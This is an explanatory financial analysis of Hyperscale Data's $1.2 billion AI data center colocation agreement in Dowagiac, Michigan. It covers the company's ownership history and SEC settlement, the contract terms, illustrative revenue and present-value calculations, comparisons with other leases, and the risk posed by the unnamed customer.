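# Hyperscale Data's $1.2 billion AI data center agreement in Michigan, and how to judge it

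## The company, the Dowagiac site and the agreement

Hyperscale Data, Inc. is a small American company listed on NYSE American under the ticker GPUS. It owns a data center in Dowagiac, a city in southwestern Michigan, which it has used mainly to mine Bitcoin. On 24 June 2026 the company announced that a subsidiary, Alliance Cloud Services (ACS), had agreed to host 20 megawatts (MW) of AI computing there for an unnamed California company. Service is due to start in the fourth quarter of 2026. The agreement has an initial term of 10 years, and the customer may extend it twice by five years. The company expects the $1.2 billion only over the full 20 years, though people often call the agreement a 10-year deal worth that amount.

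Hyperscale Data is much smaller than its name suggests. In the data center industry, a "hyperscaler" is one of the giant cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, each of which takes in more than $10 billion a quarter from cloud services alone. Hyperscale Data (2026) reported revenue of $44.8 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. It took its present name in 2024, when it announced that it would shed its other businesses and concentrate on data centers.

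### Who owns what

The company started out making power supplies. After Milton "Todd" Ault III became its largest shareholder in late 2016, it grew into a holding company. In 2025, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics listed its interests as including oil exploration, crane services, hotels and textiles. The company has had six names, and a search for its record has to include all of them. The dates below, up to 2023, come from *In the Matter of Ault Alliance, Inc* (2023), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets.

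| Name of the listed company | Period | Events under that name |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Power Corporation | until September 2017 | Ault becomes executive chairman |
| DPW Holdings | September 2017 to January 2021 | ACS agrees to buy the Dowagiac building |
| Ault Global Holdings | January to December 2021 | Bitcoin mining begins at Dowagiac |
| BitNile Holdings | December 2021 to January 2023 | The group buys the last 30% of ACS |
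| Ault Alliance | January 2023 to 2024 | Settlement with the SEC |
| Hyperscale Data | since 2024 | The June 2026 agreement |

"Ault Alliance, Inc." was the name of a subsidiary before the parent adopted the name, so the name refers to the subsidiary in DPW (2020), which introduced ACS as a new company under Ault Alliance.

Hyperscale Data, the listed company, now owns Sentinum, which owns ACS. Outside investors held 30% of ACS until May 2022. According to Data Center Dynamics' *BitNile acquires Michigan data center*, the group then bought them out through BitNile, Inc., the subsidiary that later became Sentinum. Because a subsidiary is a separate legal person, a customer who never receives the promised service ordinarily has a claim against ACS, and against the parent only if the parent has guaranteed the work.

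Outside this chain, Hyperscale Data also wholly owns Ault Capital Group (ACG), a holding company that buys businesses it considers undervalued. In December 2025, Hyperscale Data expected to divest ACG in the third quarter of 2026. BitNile was already planning in late 2021 to spin off its older units as a separate public company, and four years later the group still had a separation ahead of it. As long as Hyperscale Data owns ACG, group revenue includes ACG's sales, so a rise in group revenue may not come from the data center.

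As for Hyperscale Data itself, Data Center Dynamics reported in 2025 that a majority of it belonged to another firm, Ault & Company.

### Ault, Horne and the SEC order

Ault has been executive chairman since March 2017 and was also chief executive from December 2017 to January 2021. William Horne has been chief executive since then. He was previously chief financial officer and, for a few months, president. Between them, they have run the company for as long as it has owned the Dowagiac site.

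Most of what outsiders know about the June agreement comes from the company's own announcements, so its record with earlier announcements is relevant. In August 2023 the company, Ault and Horne settled a case with the SEC without admitting or denying the agency's findings. One finding concerned a $50 million purchase order for 25 textile-treatment machines, which the company announced in March 2017. Its share price immediately rose by more than 175%. The buyer, MTIX, was a related party. Avalanche International, which Ault chaired, acquired MTIX that year with the help of a loan from the company now called Hyperscale Data.

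In 2018 Ault told investors that the company had delivered the first machine, but the machine had actually gone to a subcontractor for finishing. That work was running late, mainly because the company had not paid its subcontractors. The company did not disclose until December 2019 that it had not yet delivered a machine. MTIX made its first delivery to a customer in November 2021.

The SEC made a similar finding about a May 2018 Twitter post in which Ault wrote that the company was mining over $400,000 of Bitcoin a month. The company had mined a total of $367,509 since January. It had also reported weaknesses in its financial controls for 24 reporting periods in a row, up to March 2023. As part of the settlement, it agreed to hire an independent consultant to review those controls.

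The violations in the order do not require proof of intent. The findings about the textile order and the mining figures concern the company and Ault. Horne's part was in the bookkeeping. He recorded $75,000 as consulting fees, although the SEC found that the company received no consulting services for the money.

The 2017 order is similar enough to the 2026 contract to suggest a working rule for the Michigan project, though it proves nothing about that contract. Under this rule, a milestone counts as met when someone outside the company has seen it or the customer has started to pay.

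### From copper mill to Bitcoin mine

The Dowagiac campus, at 415 East Prairie Ronde Street, is an old factory. The Rudy company, which made stoves and furnaces, started work on the site in about 1915 (Eby, 2008, *National Copper Products announces closing*). Sundstrand and Modine, which made coils for heating and cooling equipment, came next, followed by National Copper Products, which made copper tube. Data Center Dynamics dates the present building to 1972.

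National Copper Products closed in November 2008, eliminating 175 jobs. The building's owner then rented space to small firms. In *Business Center offers place where businesses can grow*, Jennings counted 16 of them, with 36 employees in total, in a 617,000-square-foot building (about eight soccer fields) on almost 35 acres.

The factories also left trichloroethylene, a degreasing solvent, in the soil and groundwater. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Final Decision for Proposed Soil, Soil Gas and Groundwater Cleanup* (2015) required the owner at the time, Prairie Ronde Realty, to keep pumping and treating the groundwater and to run a system under the building's floor that keeps solvent vapor out of the rooms above. The owner also had to maintain a deed restriction that limits the land to commercial or industrial use and forbids drinking the groundwater. A data center fits within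 that restriction. Builders who cut through the floor would have to allow for the vapor system.

DPW announced in December 2020 that ACS had agreed to buy the property for $3.9 million in cash, or a little over $6 a square foot. DPW estimated that replacing the building and its power, gas and rail connections would have cost about $95 million. Published dates for the purchase differ. BitNile gave January 2021, which matches the closing date DPW had expected. Data Center Dynamics has given both December 2020, the month of the purchase agreement, and May 2022, when the group bought out the other owners of ACS.

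In March 2021 Ault Global Holdings (2021) announced that it was mining Bitcoin in the building and had begun to fit out a first 30,000 square feet as a data center. By May 2022 the group had put $127 million into its Bitcoin business, Data Center Dynamics reported. About $115 million of that went on mining machines and $12.3 million, less than a tenth, on buying and improving the data center that ACS now has to convert for AI. BitNile described 100,000 square feet of the building as data center and 517,000 square feet as occupied by commercial tenants.

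Ault Global Holdings was already advertising "up to 300MW" of power at the site in 2021. Data Center Dynamics reported an actual capacity of 29 MW in 2022 and about 30 MW in 2025, when the increase to 300 MW was still an agreement in principle with the local utility.

In June 2026 the company bought 48.5 acres of adjoining woodland, bringing the campus to 83 acres. *Hyperscale Data Inc. finalizes data center campus expansion in Dowagiac* (2026), from the local news outlet Watershed Voice, reports the purchase and notes that the data center stands within 300 feet of a street with more than thirty homes. The company had announced the purchase as a way to expand the data center. In mid-July, according to Watershed Voice's *Hyperscale CEO breaks silence at contentious Dowagiac city council meeting* (2026), Horne instead told residents that he had bought the land to please its former owner and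 to keep a natural buffer. He did not explain where his planned growth would go.

By then residents had sued over the noise, and Horne told reporters that Bitcoin mining would stop within three months. In July Hyperscale Data (2026) still called itself an AI data center company "anchored by Bitcoin", but by November it had dropped that phrase.

### The terms of the trade

This kind of hosting is usually **colocation**, in which a data center's owner rents out space, power and cooling, and the customer installs its own computers. ACS has done this before on a small scale. In January 2025 Hyperscale Data announced a three-year agreement with a Silicon Valley cloud provider. According to Data Center Dynamics, the agreement covered space, power and connectivity for seven racks (cabinets of computers), with the option of five more.

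If the June agreement follows the usual pattern, ACS supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and the customer brings the AI chips, which are normally the most expensive part of an AI data center. ACS would avoid that expense and collect something close to rent, while the customer would keep whatever it earned from selling the computing.

The customer is a **neocloud**, a company that rents out computing on AI chips and often leases the buildings that house them. CoreWeave is the best-known example, and in 2024 it too leased space from a Bitcoin miner, Core Scientific. A neocloud pays its rent out of what its own customers pay for computing, but it owes that rent whether or not its chips are in use.

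Companies often arrange such services through a **master services agreement (MSA)**, a contract that sets the general terms for a customer's orders from a supplier. For instance, an MSA might set out who bears the loss if the power fails, while a later order specifies that the customer takes 5 MW from 1 January at a stated price. Some MSAs don't require the customer to buy anything until it places an order, so a signed MSA is good evidence of a sale only if it contains a minimum purchase or comes with an order.

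**Critical power** is the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling and losses. The seven racks in the 2025 agreement were to start at about 40 kilowatts each, for a total of 280 kilowatts (0.28 MW). The June agreement, at 20 MW, is much larger than anything ACS had sold to that earlier customer. It provides about seventy times as much critical power, enough for 500 such racks. The newest AI racks draw far more than 40 kilowatts each, so the real number would probably be lower.

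A data center always uses some electricity for things other than its computers, such as cooling. **Power usage effectiveness (PUE)** is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. With an illustrative PUE of 1.3, 20 MW of computers would need 20 × 1.3 = 26 MW from the grid. With a PUE of 1.5, they would need 30 MW. A data center therefore cannot sell its full grid capacity as critical power, and inefficient cooling reduces the amount it can rent out.

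### From talks to signature

Hyperscale Data went from public talk of negotiations to a signed agreement in about six weeks.

- **11 May 2026.** The company announced that it was negotiating with potential customers for AI computing capacity at Dowagiac. In Watershed Voice's *Hyperscale Data reports customer interest in expanding Dowagiac data center* (2026), published two days later, the outlet pointed out that the company had announced no signed contract, identified no potential customer and disclosed no new permit applications.
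- **15 June 2026.** The company described its negotiations as advanced.
- **24 June 2026.** The company announced that ACS had signed.

On 15 July, Hyperscale Data said it expected to sign a separate "AI Data Center and Neocloud Services Agreement" with a California-based AI company, also for the Michigan campus. The two deals are easy to confuse, but the later one was still only prospective at that date, and its megawatts and dollars do not count toward the June agreement's totals.

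Anyone who wants to know what the June agreement is worth, and whether ACS is delivering it, has six things to find out:

1. How much of the $1.2 billion must the customer pay, and how much depends on extensions that it is free to decline?
2. Who is the customer, and can it keep paying for ten years?
3. Does the campus have enough electricity today for 20 MW of computers and their cooling?
4. Can ACS turn a Bitcoin mine into an AI data center by the end of 2026, and who besides the company has seen the work?
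5. Where does the money for the conversion come from, and what does it cost the existing shareholders?
6. Could the neighbors' lawsuit or the city's noise limits delay the project or make it more expensive?

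## How to read the $1.2 billion figure

The $1.2 billion figure covers 20 years, but the initial term lasts only ten. Those ten years would bring in about $600 million at a constant price, or about $512 million if the price rises by 3% a year, because more of the $1.2 billion would then come in the later years. ACS earns either amount only if it delivers the full 20 MW.

The $1.2 billion probably covers more than the ten years Converge Digest implied. Over ten years alone, it would mean a price of $6 million a year for each megawatt, more than three times what two other data center owners get in the leases compared below. Hyperscale Data's shares still rallied on the announcement, then fell back the next day, according to Benzinga's *Hyperscale Data Stock Pulls Back After Rally* (2026).

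### What each side has agreed to

The fullest public summary of the terms is Hyperscale Data's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), dated 24 June. American listed companies use this form to tell the SEC about major events between their regular accounts. The company "filed" its description of the contract, including the $1.2 billion figure, which is conditional on ACS meeting its obligations. Investors who relied on a false or misleading statement in that description could therefore sue under a section of securities law that covers filed documents. That section does not cover the accompanying press release, which the company only "furnished".

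ACS and the customer signed on 23 June. ACS must fit out two areas of the building with 10 MW of critical power each. The target for the first was 21 September 2026, slightly earlier than the fourth-quarter start the company has given elsewhere. The target for the second is 180 days after signing, which is 20 December. The customer pays for an exclusive license to use the space.

| Term | What the company discloses in its summary |
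|---|---|
| Length | 10 years, plus two extensions of five years at the customer's choice |
| Charge at signing | $5 million, refundable only if ACS fails to substantially complete the fit-out and the customer terminates for that reason |
| Security deposit | $5.6 million in cash, shrinking by a third of the original sum each year |
| Fit-out payments | One-time payments by the customer for both phases; no amounts |
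| Monthly fee | Depends on the kilowatts delivered; the customer prepays part of it; no price |
| Minimum payment | No details |
| Yearly price increases | No details |
| Electricity | No indication of whether the fee includes it |
| Delay or poor service | The contract has service credits and penalties; no details |
| Early termination | The customer can leave if ACS does not substantially complete the fit-out; no details of other rights |
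| Extra capacity | A right of first offer on 32 MW, "if available" |

Two phrases in the summary suggest contract terms that it omits. The company refers to recurring charges "for each Contract Year", which suggests a price schedule that varies by year. It also bases the monthly fee on kilowatts delivered rather than kilowatts used, so the customer probably owes the fee for any capacity that ACS makes available, even if the customer's computers sit idle.

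The contract is the place to settle such questions. Hyperscale Data attached it to the filing as Exhibit 10.1, with confidential passages blacked out and some schedules omitted. The clauses that matter most to the deal's value cover the minimum payment, the yearly price increase, the early termination charge and electricity.

Another operator's standard contract, TRG (2024), for example, raises base monthly charges every January by at least 3.5%, and by more if consumer prices or TRG's power costs have risen faster. A customer that ends an order early must pay a lump sum equal to a percentage of the order's total fees. If ACS has a similar termination clause with a high percentage, it has a fairly firm legal claim to the ten-year revenue. If the customer can leave cheaply on short notice, ten years is only the maximum length of the first term.

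The company's definition of the ten years also makes some delays more expensive than others. The first contract year ends a year after the first 10 MW enters service or a year after 23 December 2026, whichever is later. Nine more contract years follow, and the term then runs to the end of that calendar month. If ACS delivers the first phase in March 2027, for example, the end of the term moves to 2037 and ACS still gets its ten years. But the definition doesn't extend the term for a late second phase, so ACS would have fewer months to charge for it. At an average price of $250 per kilowatt-month, each lost month on 10 MW would cost ACS $2.5 million.

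On 29 June, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that the customer had deposited about $10.6 million, the sum of the $5 million charge and the $5.6 million deposit. A payment is better evidence of a real customer than a signature alone, though the company itself reported it. Readers can also check the company's quarterly accounts, where a refundable deposit should appear as a liability.

The payment is less than 1% of the $1.2 billion figure, and more than half of the payment is a security deposit that ACS must eventually return. If the customer does not default, the deposit falls to about $3.7 million in December 2027 and $1.9 million in December 2028. It reaches zero in December 2029, with about seven years left in the initial term.

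### From the headline to a monthly price

The illustrative calculations below spread the $1.2 billion over 20 years in two simple ways, but the real price schedule may differ from both. They also treat the whole amount as recurring revenue from a full 20 MW.

At a constant price:

- $1.2 billion ÷ 20 years = $60 million a year
- $60 million ÷ 20 MW = $3 million per MW-year (one megawatt supplied for one year)
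- $3 million ÷ 12 months ÷ 1,000 kilowatts = $250 per kilowatt-month

The last unit is the one in which data center owners usually quote rents.

Many long contracts raise the price each year instead. With a 3% annual increase, revenue over 20 years totals R × (1.03²⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.03, or about 26.87 × R, where R is first-year revenue. For a total of $1.2 billion, first-year revenue would be about $44.7 million, or $186 per kilowatt-month. The price would reach $326 per kilowatt-month by the twentieth year.

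| | Constant price | Price rising 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First-year revenue | $60 million | $44.7 million |
| Years 1–10 (initial term) | $600 million | $512 million |
| Years 11–15 (first extension) | $300 million | $319 million |
| Years 16–20 (second extension) | $300 million | $369 million |
| Total | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

Because the $1.2 billion total is fixed, a steeper yearly price increase means a lower starting price and less revenue for ACS in the initial term. A yearly increase would help ACS if the starting price were fixed instead. With TRG's minimum increase of 3.5% a year, the first ten years would bring in about $498 million.

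The $1.2 billion may also include the customer's one-time fit-out payments. If it does, the average recurring price is lower than calculated above, by $0.25 million per MW-year for every $100 million of those payments.

### Why the estimate rose by a fifth

In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 15 June, nine days before the announcement, Hyperscale Data expected the same 20 MW to be worth "in excess of $1.0 billion over a 20 year period", or $2.5 billion with additional capacity. On 24 June the company raised these figures to $1.2 billion and $3.0 billion, and its filing that day gave no reason for the change.

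The two sets of numbers do not technically conflict, since $1.2 billion is "in excess of" $1.0 billion. The company may have rounded down while it was still negotiating. But both figures rose by 20%, which would also fit a change in an assumption that applies to every megawatt, such as the starting price or the annual increase.

A constant $50 million a year adds up to $1.0 billion over 20 years. If that amount grows by only 1.9% a year, the total reaches $1.2 billion. A headline figure like this depends heavily on what the company assumes about the 2040s.

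### What the payments are worth today

A dollar due in 2046 is worth much less than a dollar now, because a dollar now can earn a return in the meantime and the later payment may never arrive. Present value accounts for this by reducing each future payment by a discount rate for every year until it is due. At 10%, a dollar due in ten years is worth 39 cents today, and one due in 20 years is worth 15 cents.

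The right discount rate depends on the risk. For a long contract with an unnamed customer, 10% is a reasonable round figure, though it may be too low. One class of Hyperscale Data's preferred shares carries a 13% dividend, which gives some idea of the return investors have wanted for funding the company. The table uses both rates and assumes each year's revenue arrives at the end of the year.

| Present value of revenue | Constant price | Price rising 3% a year |
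|---|---|---|
| Initial term, at 10% | $369 million | $307 million |
| Maximum term, at 10% | $511 million | $467 million |
| Initial term, at 13% | $326 million | $270 million |
| Maximum term, at 13% | $421 million | $377 million |

At a 10% discount rate, the initial term has a present value of about $300 million to $370 million. The extensions make up at least half of the $1.2 billion but add only about $140 million to $160 million of present value, because those payments are so far away. Whether the customer extends therefore matters less than it first appears. The first few years and the dates on which ACS delivers the two phases matter much more.

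All of these figures are revenue. ACS still has to pay for the conversion, the staff, the repairs and possibly the electricity before it makes a profit, so the contract is worth less to shareholders than any number in the table.

On 14 September, Hyperscale Data (2026) set a minimum sale price of $750 million for the Michigan data center and said management believed its value could reach or exceed $1.25 billion. The June agreement alone cannot justify that minimum on any ordinary assumptions. At a constant price, 20 years of revenue have a present value of $750 million, before any costs, only if the discount rate is about 5%.

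A buyer who paid $750 million would therefore be paying a large amount for something else, presumably the land and the prospect of more power and customers. That might be sensible if the site can grow tenfold. But $750 million is the minimum the seller chose, which is weak evidence of what a buyer would pay.

### Will the customer extend?

Only the customer can decide to extend the agreement, and it has ten years to see how the market develops. It has no reason to commit early, even if it is happy with Dowagiac.

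Suppose, for illustration, that the customer has a 50% chance of taking the first extension and, if it does, a 50% chance of taking the second. At a constant price, the expected revenue is $600 million + ½ × $300 million + ¼ × $300 million = $825 million. It would be $1.2 billion only if both extensions were certain.

A tenant with an option to renew will tend to use it when the contract price is below the market price and leave when it is above. ACS therefore risks losing the customer when the contract is most valuable to ACS, and will tend to keep the customer when someone else would pay more. The average of $3 million per MW-year looks high next to the other leases compared below. If the customer really is paying that much, it has a good reason to look elsewhere in 2036.

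Moving 20 MW of computers is expensive and interrupts the service that the neocloud customer sells, which gives it a reason to stay. But AI chips age quickly. By 2036 the customer will probably have replaced its first machines at least once, and replacing them is a natural time to change buildings.

Hyperscale Data does not explain in its summary how the contract sets the price for the extension years. If the contract fixes the price in advance, the problem above applies in full. If the two sides reset the price to the market level, the customer is more likely to stay, but nobody can know today what those years will bring in.

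### The extra 32 MW

The $3.0 billion figure depends on even more conditions. The customer must take both extensions and use its right to another 32 MW within two years of signing, by 23 June 2028.

That right is weaker than an option, which would let the customer demand the capacity on agreed terms. A right of first offer normally requires only that the owner offer the capacity to this customer before offering it to others. The words "if available" weaken it further, because ACS must first have capacity to offer. The campus had roughly 30 MW in 2025, and 32 MW of computers alone would draw more than that.

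The extra capacity accounts for $1.8 billion of the total, or $56 million for each additional megawatt, compared with $60 million for each of the first 20. The company seems to assume about the same price for the expansion, with a somewhat later start and so fewer years of payments.

At $3 million per MW-year, the 32 MW expansion would earn $960 million over ten full years. If it came online two years after the first 20 MW and the contract ended at the same time for all 52 MW, it would earn $768 million. Adding the $600 million from the first 20 MW gives a total of roughly $1.4 billion to $1.6 billion for the initial term. A customer that took the whole expansion would therefore pay only about half of the $3.0 billion unless it also extended the contract.

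The sensible value to give the expansion now is close to zero. It can go up when ACS has the power and the customer places an order.

### How the price compares with other leases

Some headline figures for data center leases cover only the base term, while others include possible extensions, so they need to be put on the same basis before they are compared. Hut 8, a Bitcoin miner that has moved into AI data centers, has a lease with a headline value of at least $9.8 billion, which covers only the 15-year base term. With extensions, the value rises to $25.1 billion. Hyperscale Data's $1.2 billion already includes extensions, and without them it would be around $500 million to $600 million.

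Hut 8's numbers are also consistent with the 3% annual increase used above. The extensions add $15.3 billion, which is 1.56 times the base term's $9.8 billion. If they last another 15 years in total, a price that rises by 3% a year would produce this ratio, because 1.03¹⁵ ≈ 1.56. Increases of about 3% therefore seem a fair assumption for a contract of this type.

Three other leases provide a price comparison. Applied Digital, a data center developer, has a 15-year lease for 300 MW worth up to $7.5 billion. Giga Energy has a 10-year agreement for 60 MW worth about $1 billion. Ionic Digital, another Bitcoin miner, leases a Texas site to the neocloud Nscale. According to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers*, that lease covers 234 MW for 126 months and should generate about $1.95 billion.

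| Owner | Capacity | Years counted | Revenue | Average per MW-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital | 300 MW | 15 | up to $7.5 billion | $1.67 million |
| Giga Energy | 60 MW | 10 | about $1 billion | $1.67 million |
| Ionic Digital | 234 MW | 10.5 | about $1.95 billion | $0.79 million |
| ACS, constant price | 20 MW | 10 | $600 million | $3.00 million |
| ACS, price rising 3% a year | 20 MW | 10 | $512 million | $2.56 million |

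The Ionic lease is the least comparable. It is a triple-net lease, in which the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. The 234 MW may also be the site's total power rather than its critical power. With a PUE of 1.3, that would leave 180 MW for computers and raise the average to about $1.03 million per MW-year, still well below the others.

Applied Digital and Giga Energy are better benchmarks. Both average about $139 per kilowatt-month, and Applied Digital's figure is a maximum. ACS's constant price of $250 is 80% higher. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026), subtitled "Not All Megawatts Are Created Equal", connects recent deals by Hut 8 and Giga Energy with access to power, customers' commitments and financing. The question is what could make a megawatt in Dowagiac worth so much more.

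### What could explain the gap

**Price increases.** The ACS average covers 20 years and the others cover 10 or 15, so it includes more of the later years, when prices are higher. Comparing periods of equal length removes some of the difference. With a 3% annual increase, ACS would average $2.56 million per MW-year over its first ten years, 54% more than Giga Energy. Over its first 15 years, it would average $2.77 million, 66% more than Applied Digital. Price increases could explain the whole difference only if they were very steep. Starting from $1.67 million per MW-year, the price would have to rise 5.8% every year for 20 years to reach a total of $1.2 billion.

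**Electricity.** Tenants on large leases usually pay for their own power. In a smaller colocation contract, the fee may include power, or the owner may pass the bill on to the customer and count the payment as revenue. With a PUE of 1.3, the site would draw 26 MW all year and use about 228,000 megawatt-hours. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $18.2 million a year, or $0.91 million per MW-year.

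Subtracting that from the constant price lowers it from $3.00 million to $2.09 million, still 25% above the benchmark. Subtracting it from the ten-year average with 3% increases lowers that figure from $2.56 million to $1.65 million, almost exactly what Giga Energy gets. Electricity and ordinary price increases together could therefore account for the entire gap.

If this is the explanation, the headline figure is less impressive, because about $364 million of the $1.2 billion would pass from the customer through ACS to the utility over 20 years, and ACS would make little or no profit on it. A buyer comparing this contract with Applied Digital's would need to subtract that amount first.

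ACS agreed to supply "colocation and related data center services", and the customer will also make one-time payments for the fit-out. These could raise the total, but they would have to be very large to explain the gap alone. The gap of $1.33 million per MW-year is about $27 million a year on 20 MW, or more than $530 million over 20 years. Because the customer brings its own computers, that would be a lot to pay for technicians and network connections.

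**Small scale.** Small customers often pay more per kilowatt, because the owner spreads the cost of design, management and spare equipment over less capacity. The benchmarks give little support for this at the relevant size, since Applied Digital's lease is five times as large as Giga Energy's and has the same average price. Two leases are too few to rule out an effect, and 20 MW is smaller than either, but scale alone is unlikely to add 80% to the price.

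**Customer risk.** An owner may charge a risky customer more to make up for the chance that it stops paying. Suppose the customer has a 6% chance of disappearing each year, and ACS never finds a replacement. Over 20 years, ACS would then expect to collect about 56% of the contract revenue, which reduces $3 million per MW-year to $1.67 million, the same as the benchmark. If risk explained the whole gap, ACS would be assuming a 46% chance that its customer disappears within the ten-year initial term.

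The Ionic lease shows another way to handle this risk. The Energy Mag reported that Nvidia guaranteed up to $860.3 million of Nscale's rent during the first five years, which is 44% of the expected revenue from the whole lease. Hyperscale Data's summary of the Dowagiac contract mentions a $5.6 million deposit but no guarantor.

The deposit may be another clue to the price. Landlords often set deposits as a number of months' rent, and $5.6 million is $280 for each of the 20,000 kilowatts. If that represents two months' fees, the starting fee is $140 per kilowatt-month, almost the same as the $139 average for Applied Digital and Giga Energy. With 3% annual increases, a $140 fee would bring in about $900 million over 20 years. The remaining $300 million would have to come from electricity, fit-out payments and other services, and the electricity estimate above is already slightly more than that.

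This is a guess, since the company has not explained how it set the deposit, and one month's fee at $280 would fit the same number. But the guess doesn't require an unusual price. If it is right, the June agreement is a fairly ordinary colocation contract with the power bill included, and the fee itself brings in about $385 million during the initial term.

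## Checking who will pay

All the estimates of the June agreement's value depend on the customer paying every month until at least 2036. The obvious first step in checking whether the customer can pay is to look it up, but Hyperscale Data has not published the customer's name.

### An unnamed neocloud

Hyperscale Data called the other party only "the Customer" in its June filing, and described it in press releases as a neocloud based in California. On 2 September, Hyperscale Data (2026) reported that the customer had inspected the building and agreed that Bitcoin mining there should stop immediately, but still did not name it. A day later, Oladimeji (2026), in *Hyperscale Data Ends Cryptomining Operations At Michigan Data Center*, also described the customer as unnamed. California has many neoclouds, so these descriptions are too general to identify the customer.

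In the June filing, Hyperscale Data told the SEC that neither it nor its affiliates had any material relationship with the customer apart from this agreement. If that is true, the June agreement differs in an important way from the 2017 textile-machine order, in which the buyer was a related party.

The SEC can find out who the customer is, because Hyperscale Data agreed to give the agency an unredacted copy of the contract on request. A company may redact terms from a published contract only if the terms are immaterial to investors and the company treats them as confidential. If the customer's name is among the redactions, Hyperscale Data has in effect judged it immaterial, which is hard to defend when so much depends on a single customer.

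AI companies often keep their suppliers secret, so anonymity alone is not a sign of a weak customer. But a seller can describe a customer's credit without naming the customer. In August 2026 the data center operator HIVE announced a $350 million contract with an "investment-grade" customer, meaning one that rating agencies consider unlikely to default, according to w.media's *HIVE's BUZZ HPC secures five-year, US$ 350 million AI infrastructure deal* (2026). Hyperscale Data has told investors which state its customer is in, but nothing about the customer's credit.

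The company's annual accounts should show whether a large customer is paying. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its revenue from any customer that provides at least 10% of the total, although it can leave out the customer's name. At a constant price, the June customer would pay about $15 million a quarter. Adding that to the group's third-quarter revenue of $44.8 million would make the customer's share about 25% of the total. If ACS delivers on time, such a customer should appear in the accounts for 2027.

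### Two other Californian customers

Hyperscale Data has also announced a small Californian customer for the Dowagiac campus and a prospective one.

The small customer is the Silicon Valley cloud provider that agreed in 2025 to rent seven cabinets. According to The Fly's *Hyperscale Data unit signs pact in support of AI implementation*, the cooling could handle 80 kilowatts per cabinet, twice the initial 40. Even if the customer took its five optional cabinets and ran all 12 at that level, it would use 0.96 MW, less than 5% of the capacity in the June agreement.

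At $250 per kilowatt-month, the initial 280 kilowatts would bring in $70,000 a month, compared with $5 million for 20 MW. Bitcoin mining, the site's main business until September, involves no customers who might fail to pay. ACS therefore has almost no track record of choosing tenants that owe tens of millions of dollars a year, or collecting from them.

The prospective customer is a "California-based AI company". On 15 July 2026, Hyperscale Data expected to sign an agreement with it "in the coming weeks". Horne said the deal would not be comparable in size to the June agreement, but that it mattered because Hyperscale Data would provide the neocloud services directly. Hyperscale Data would also have to supply the AI chips, which the June customer is expected to bring itself, so it would need much more capital per megawatt.

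This is probably not the June customer, which already sells neocloud services and would have less reason to buy them. Converge Digest's *Hyperscale Data Targets New AI Compute and Neocloud Services Agreement* (2026) treats the two as separate companies. Hyperscale Data's wording also suggests they are separate, though the company did not say so outright.

Hyperscale Data does not appear to have signed the July agreement. It had promised to release the terms, the schedule and more details about the customer. In its September update, seven weeks later, it discussed room for additional customers at the site but didn't mention this one, and it doesn't seem to have announced a signing since. Companies don't have to announce every contract, but Hyperscale Data announced one for only seven cabinets in 2025, so it would probably have announced this one too.

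### What the $10.6 million proves

The only money the customer is publicly known to have paid is the $10.6 million that Hyperscale Data reported on 29 June. It equals about two months of average revenue under the maximum-term estimate.

The customer gets the $5.6 million deposit back if it keeps paying, so all it has given up so far is the $5 million signing charge, or about one month's revenue. If the company's report is accurate, that is enough to show that the customer exists and is serious, but it is much weaker evidence that the customer can pay in 2030. A start-up that had just raised money could afford the $10.6 million in total and still fail two years later.

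Some suppliers get more in advance. QumulusAI, which rents out AI chips, signed three-year contracts in June 2026 worth more than $124 million, including nearly $21.9 million in upfront commitments, according to Georgia CEO's *QumulusAl Signs More Than $124 Million in AI Inference Infrastructure Agreements* (2026). That is about 18% of the total, or more than six months of revenue. The $10.6 million is less than 2% of the roughly $600 million that ACS might collect over ten years. The comparison is imperfect because QumulusAI has to supply expensive chips, so it has more reason to ask for money early.

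The customer's prepaid fees and fit-out payments could protect ACS better than the deposit does. If they cover most of the conversion cost, ACS will have less of its own money at risk.

### If the customer stops paying

A ten-year contract gives ACS a legal claim to ten years of fees, but that claim is worth very little if the customer has no money.

Suppose the customer fails at the end of 2029, three years into the contract. ACS needs a year to find a replacement, which pays $139 per kilowatt-month, the average in the Applied Digital and Giga Energy leases. If the original price was a constant $250, ACS loses $60 million in the empty year and about $27 million in each of the next six. The total loss is about $220 million, more than half of the $420 million the customer still owed for the initial term. By then, the security deposit has fallen to zero.

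The loss would be smaller if the original fee was close to $140, as the size of the deposit may suggest. ACS would then mainly lose about $34 million in fees for the year without a tenant. An unusually high fee benefits ACS only as long as the customer can pay it.

In the United States, a bankrupt tenant can abandon a lease, and the law then caps the landlord's claim for future rent at the greater of one year's rent or 15% of the remaining term, up to three years' rent. In the example with the $250 price, ACS could claim about $63 million. After lenders with collateral were paid, ACS would have to share whatever was left with the customer's other unsecured creditors. The June agreement grants a license to use the space, so a court might not apply the cap for leases, but ACS would still have to collect any larger claim from the same bankrupt company.

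### The protections a landlord can ask for

| Protection | How it works | What Hyperscale Data has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The landlord keeps it if the tenant defaults | $5.6 million, falling to zero by December 2029 |
| Letter of credit | A bank pays the landlord on demand if the tenant defaults | None |
| Parent guarantee | The tenant's parent company owes the rent if the tenant doesn't pay | None |
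| Minimum payment | The tenant owes a set amount, however little it uses | No minimum; the fee depends on the kilowatts ACS delivers |
| A stronger company's backing | A supplier or major customer of the tenant covers unpaid rent | None |

A letter of credit is valuable because the bank still has to pay if the tenant goes bankrupt. Banks often ask a young company to put up cash for one, so a tenant that can't raise money may not be able to get it. The value of a parent guarantee depends on the parent's finances. A minimum payment increases what the tenant owes without making it more able to pay.

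When the tenant is a young neocloud, backing from a stronger company may be the landlord's best protection. In Texas, for example, Nvidia has guaranteed Nscale's rent. The lease should bring in an average of about $186 million a year, and the guarantee covers up to roughly 93% of five years' rent at that average. For that period, the landlord, Ionic Digital, is relying mainly on Nvidia's credit rather than Nscale's.

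Based on $60 million a year, a guarantee on the same scale at Dowagiac would be about $278 million. The deposit is 2% of that.

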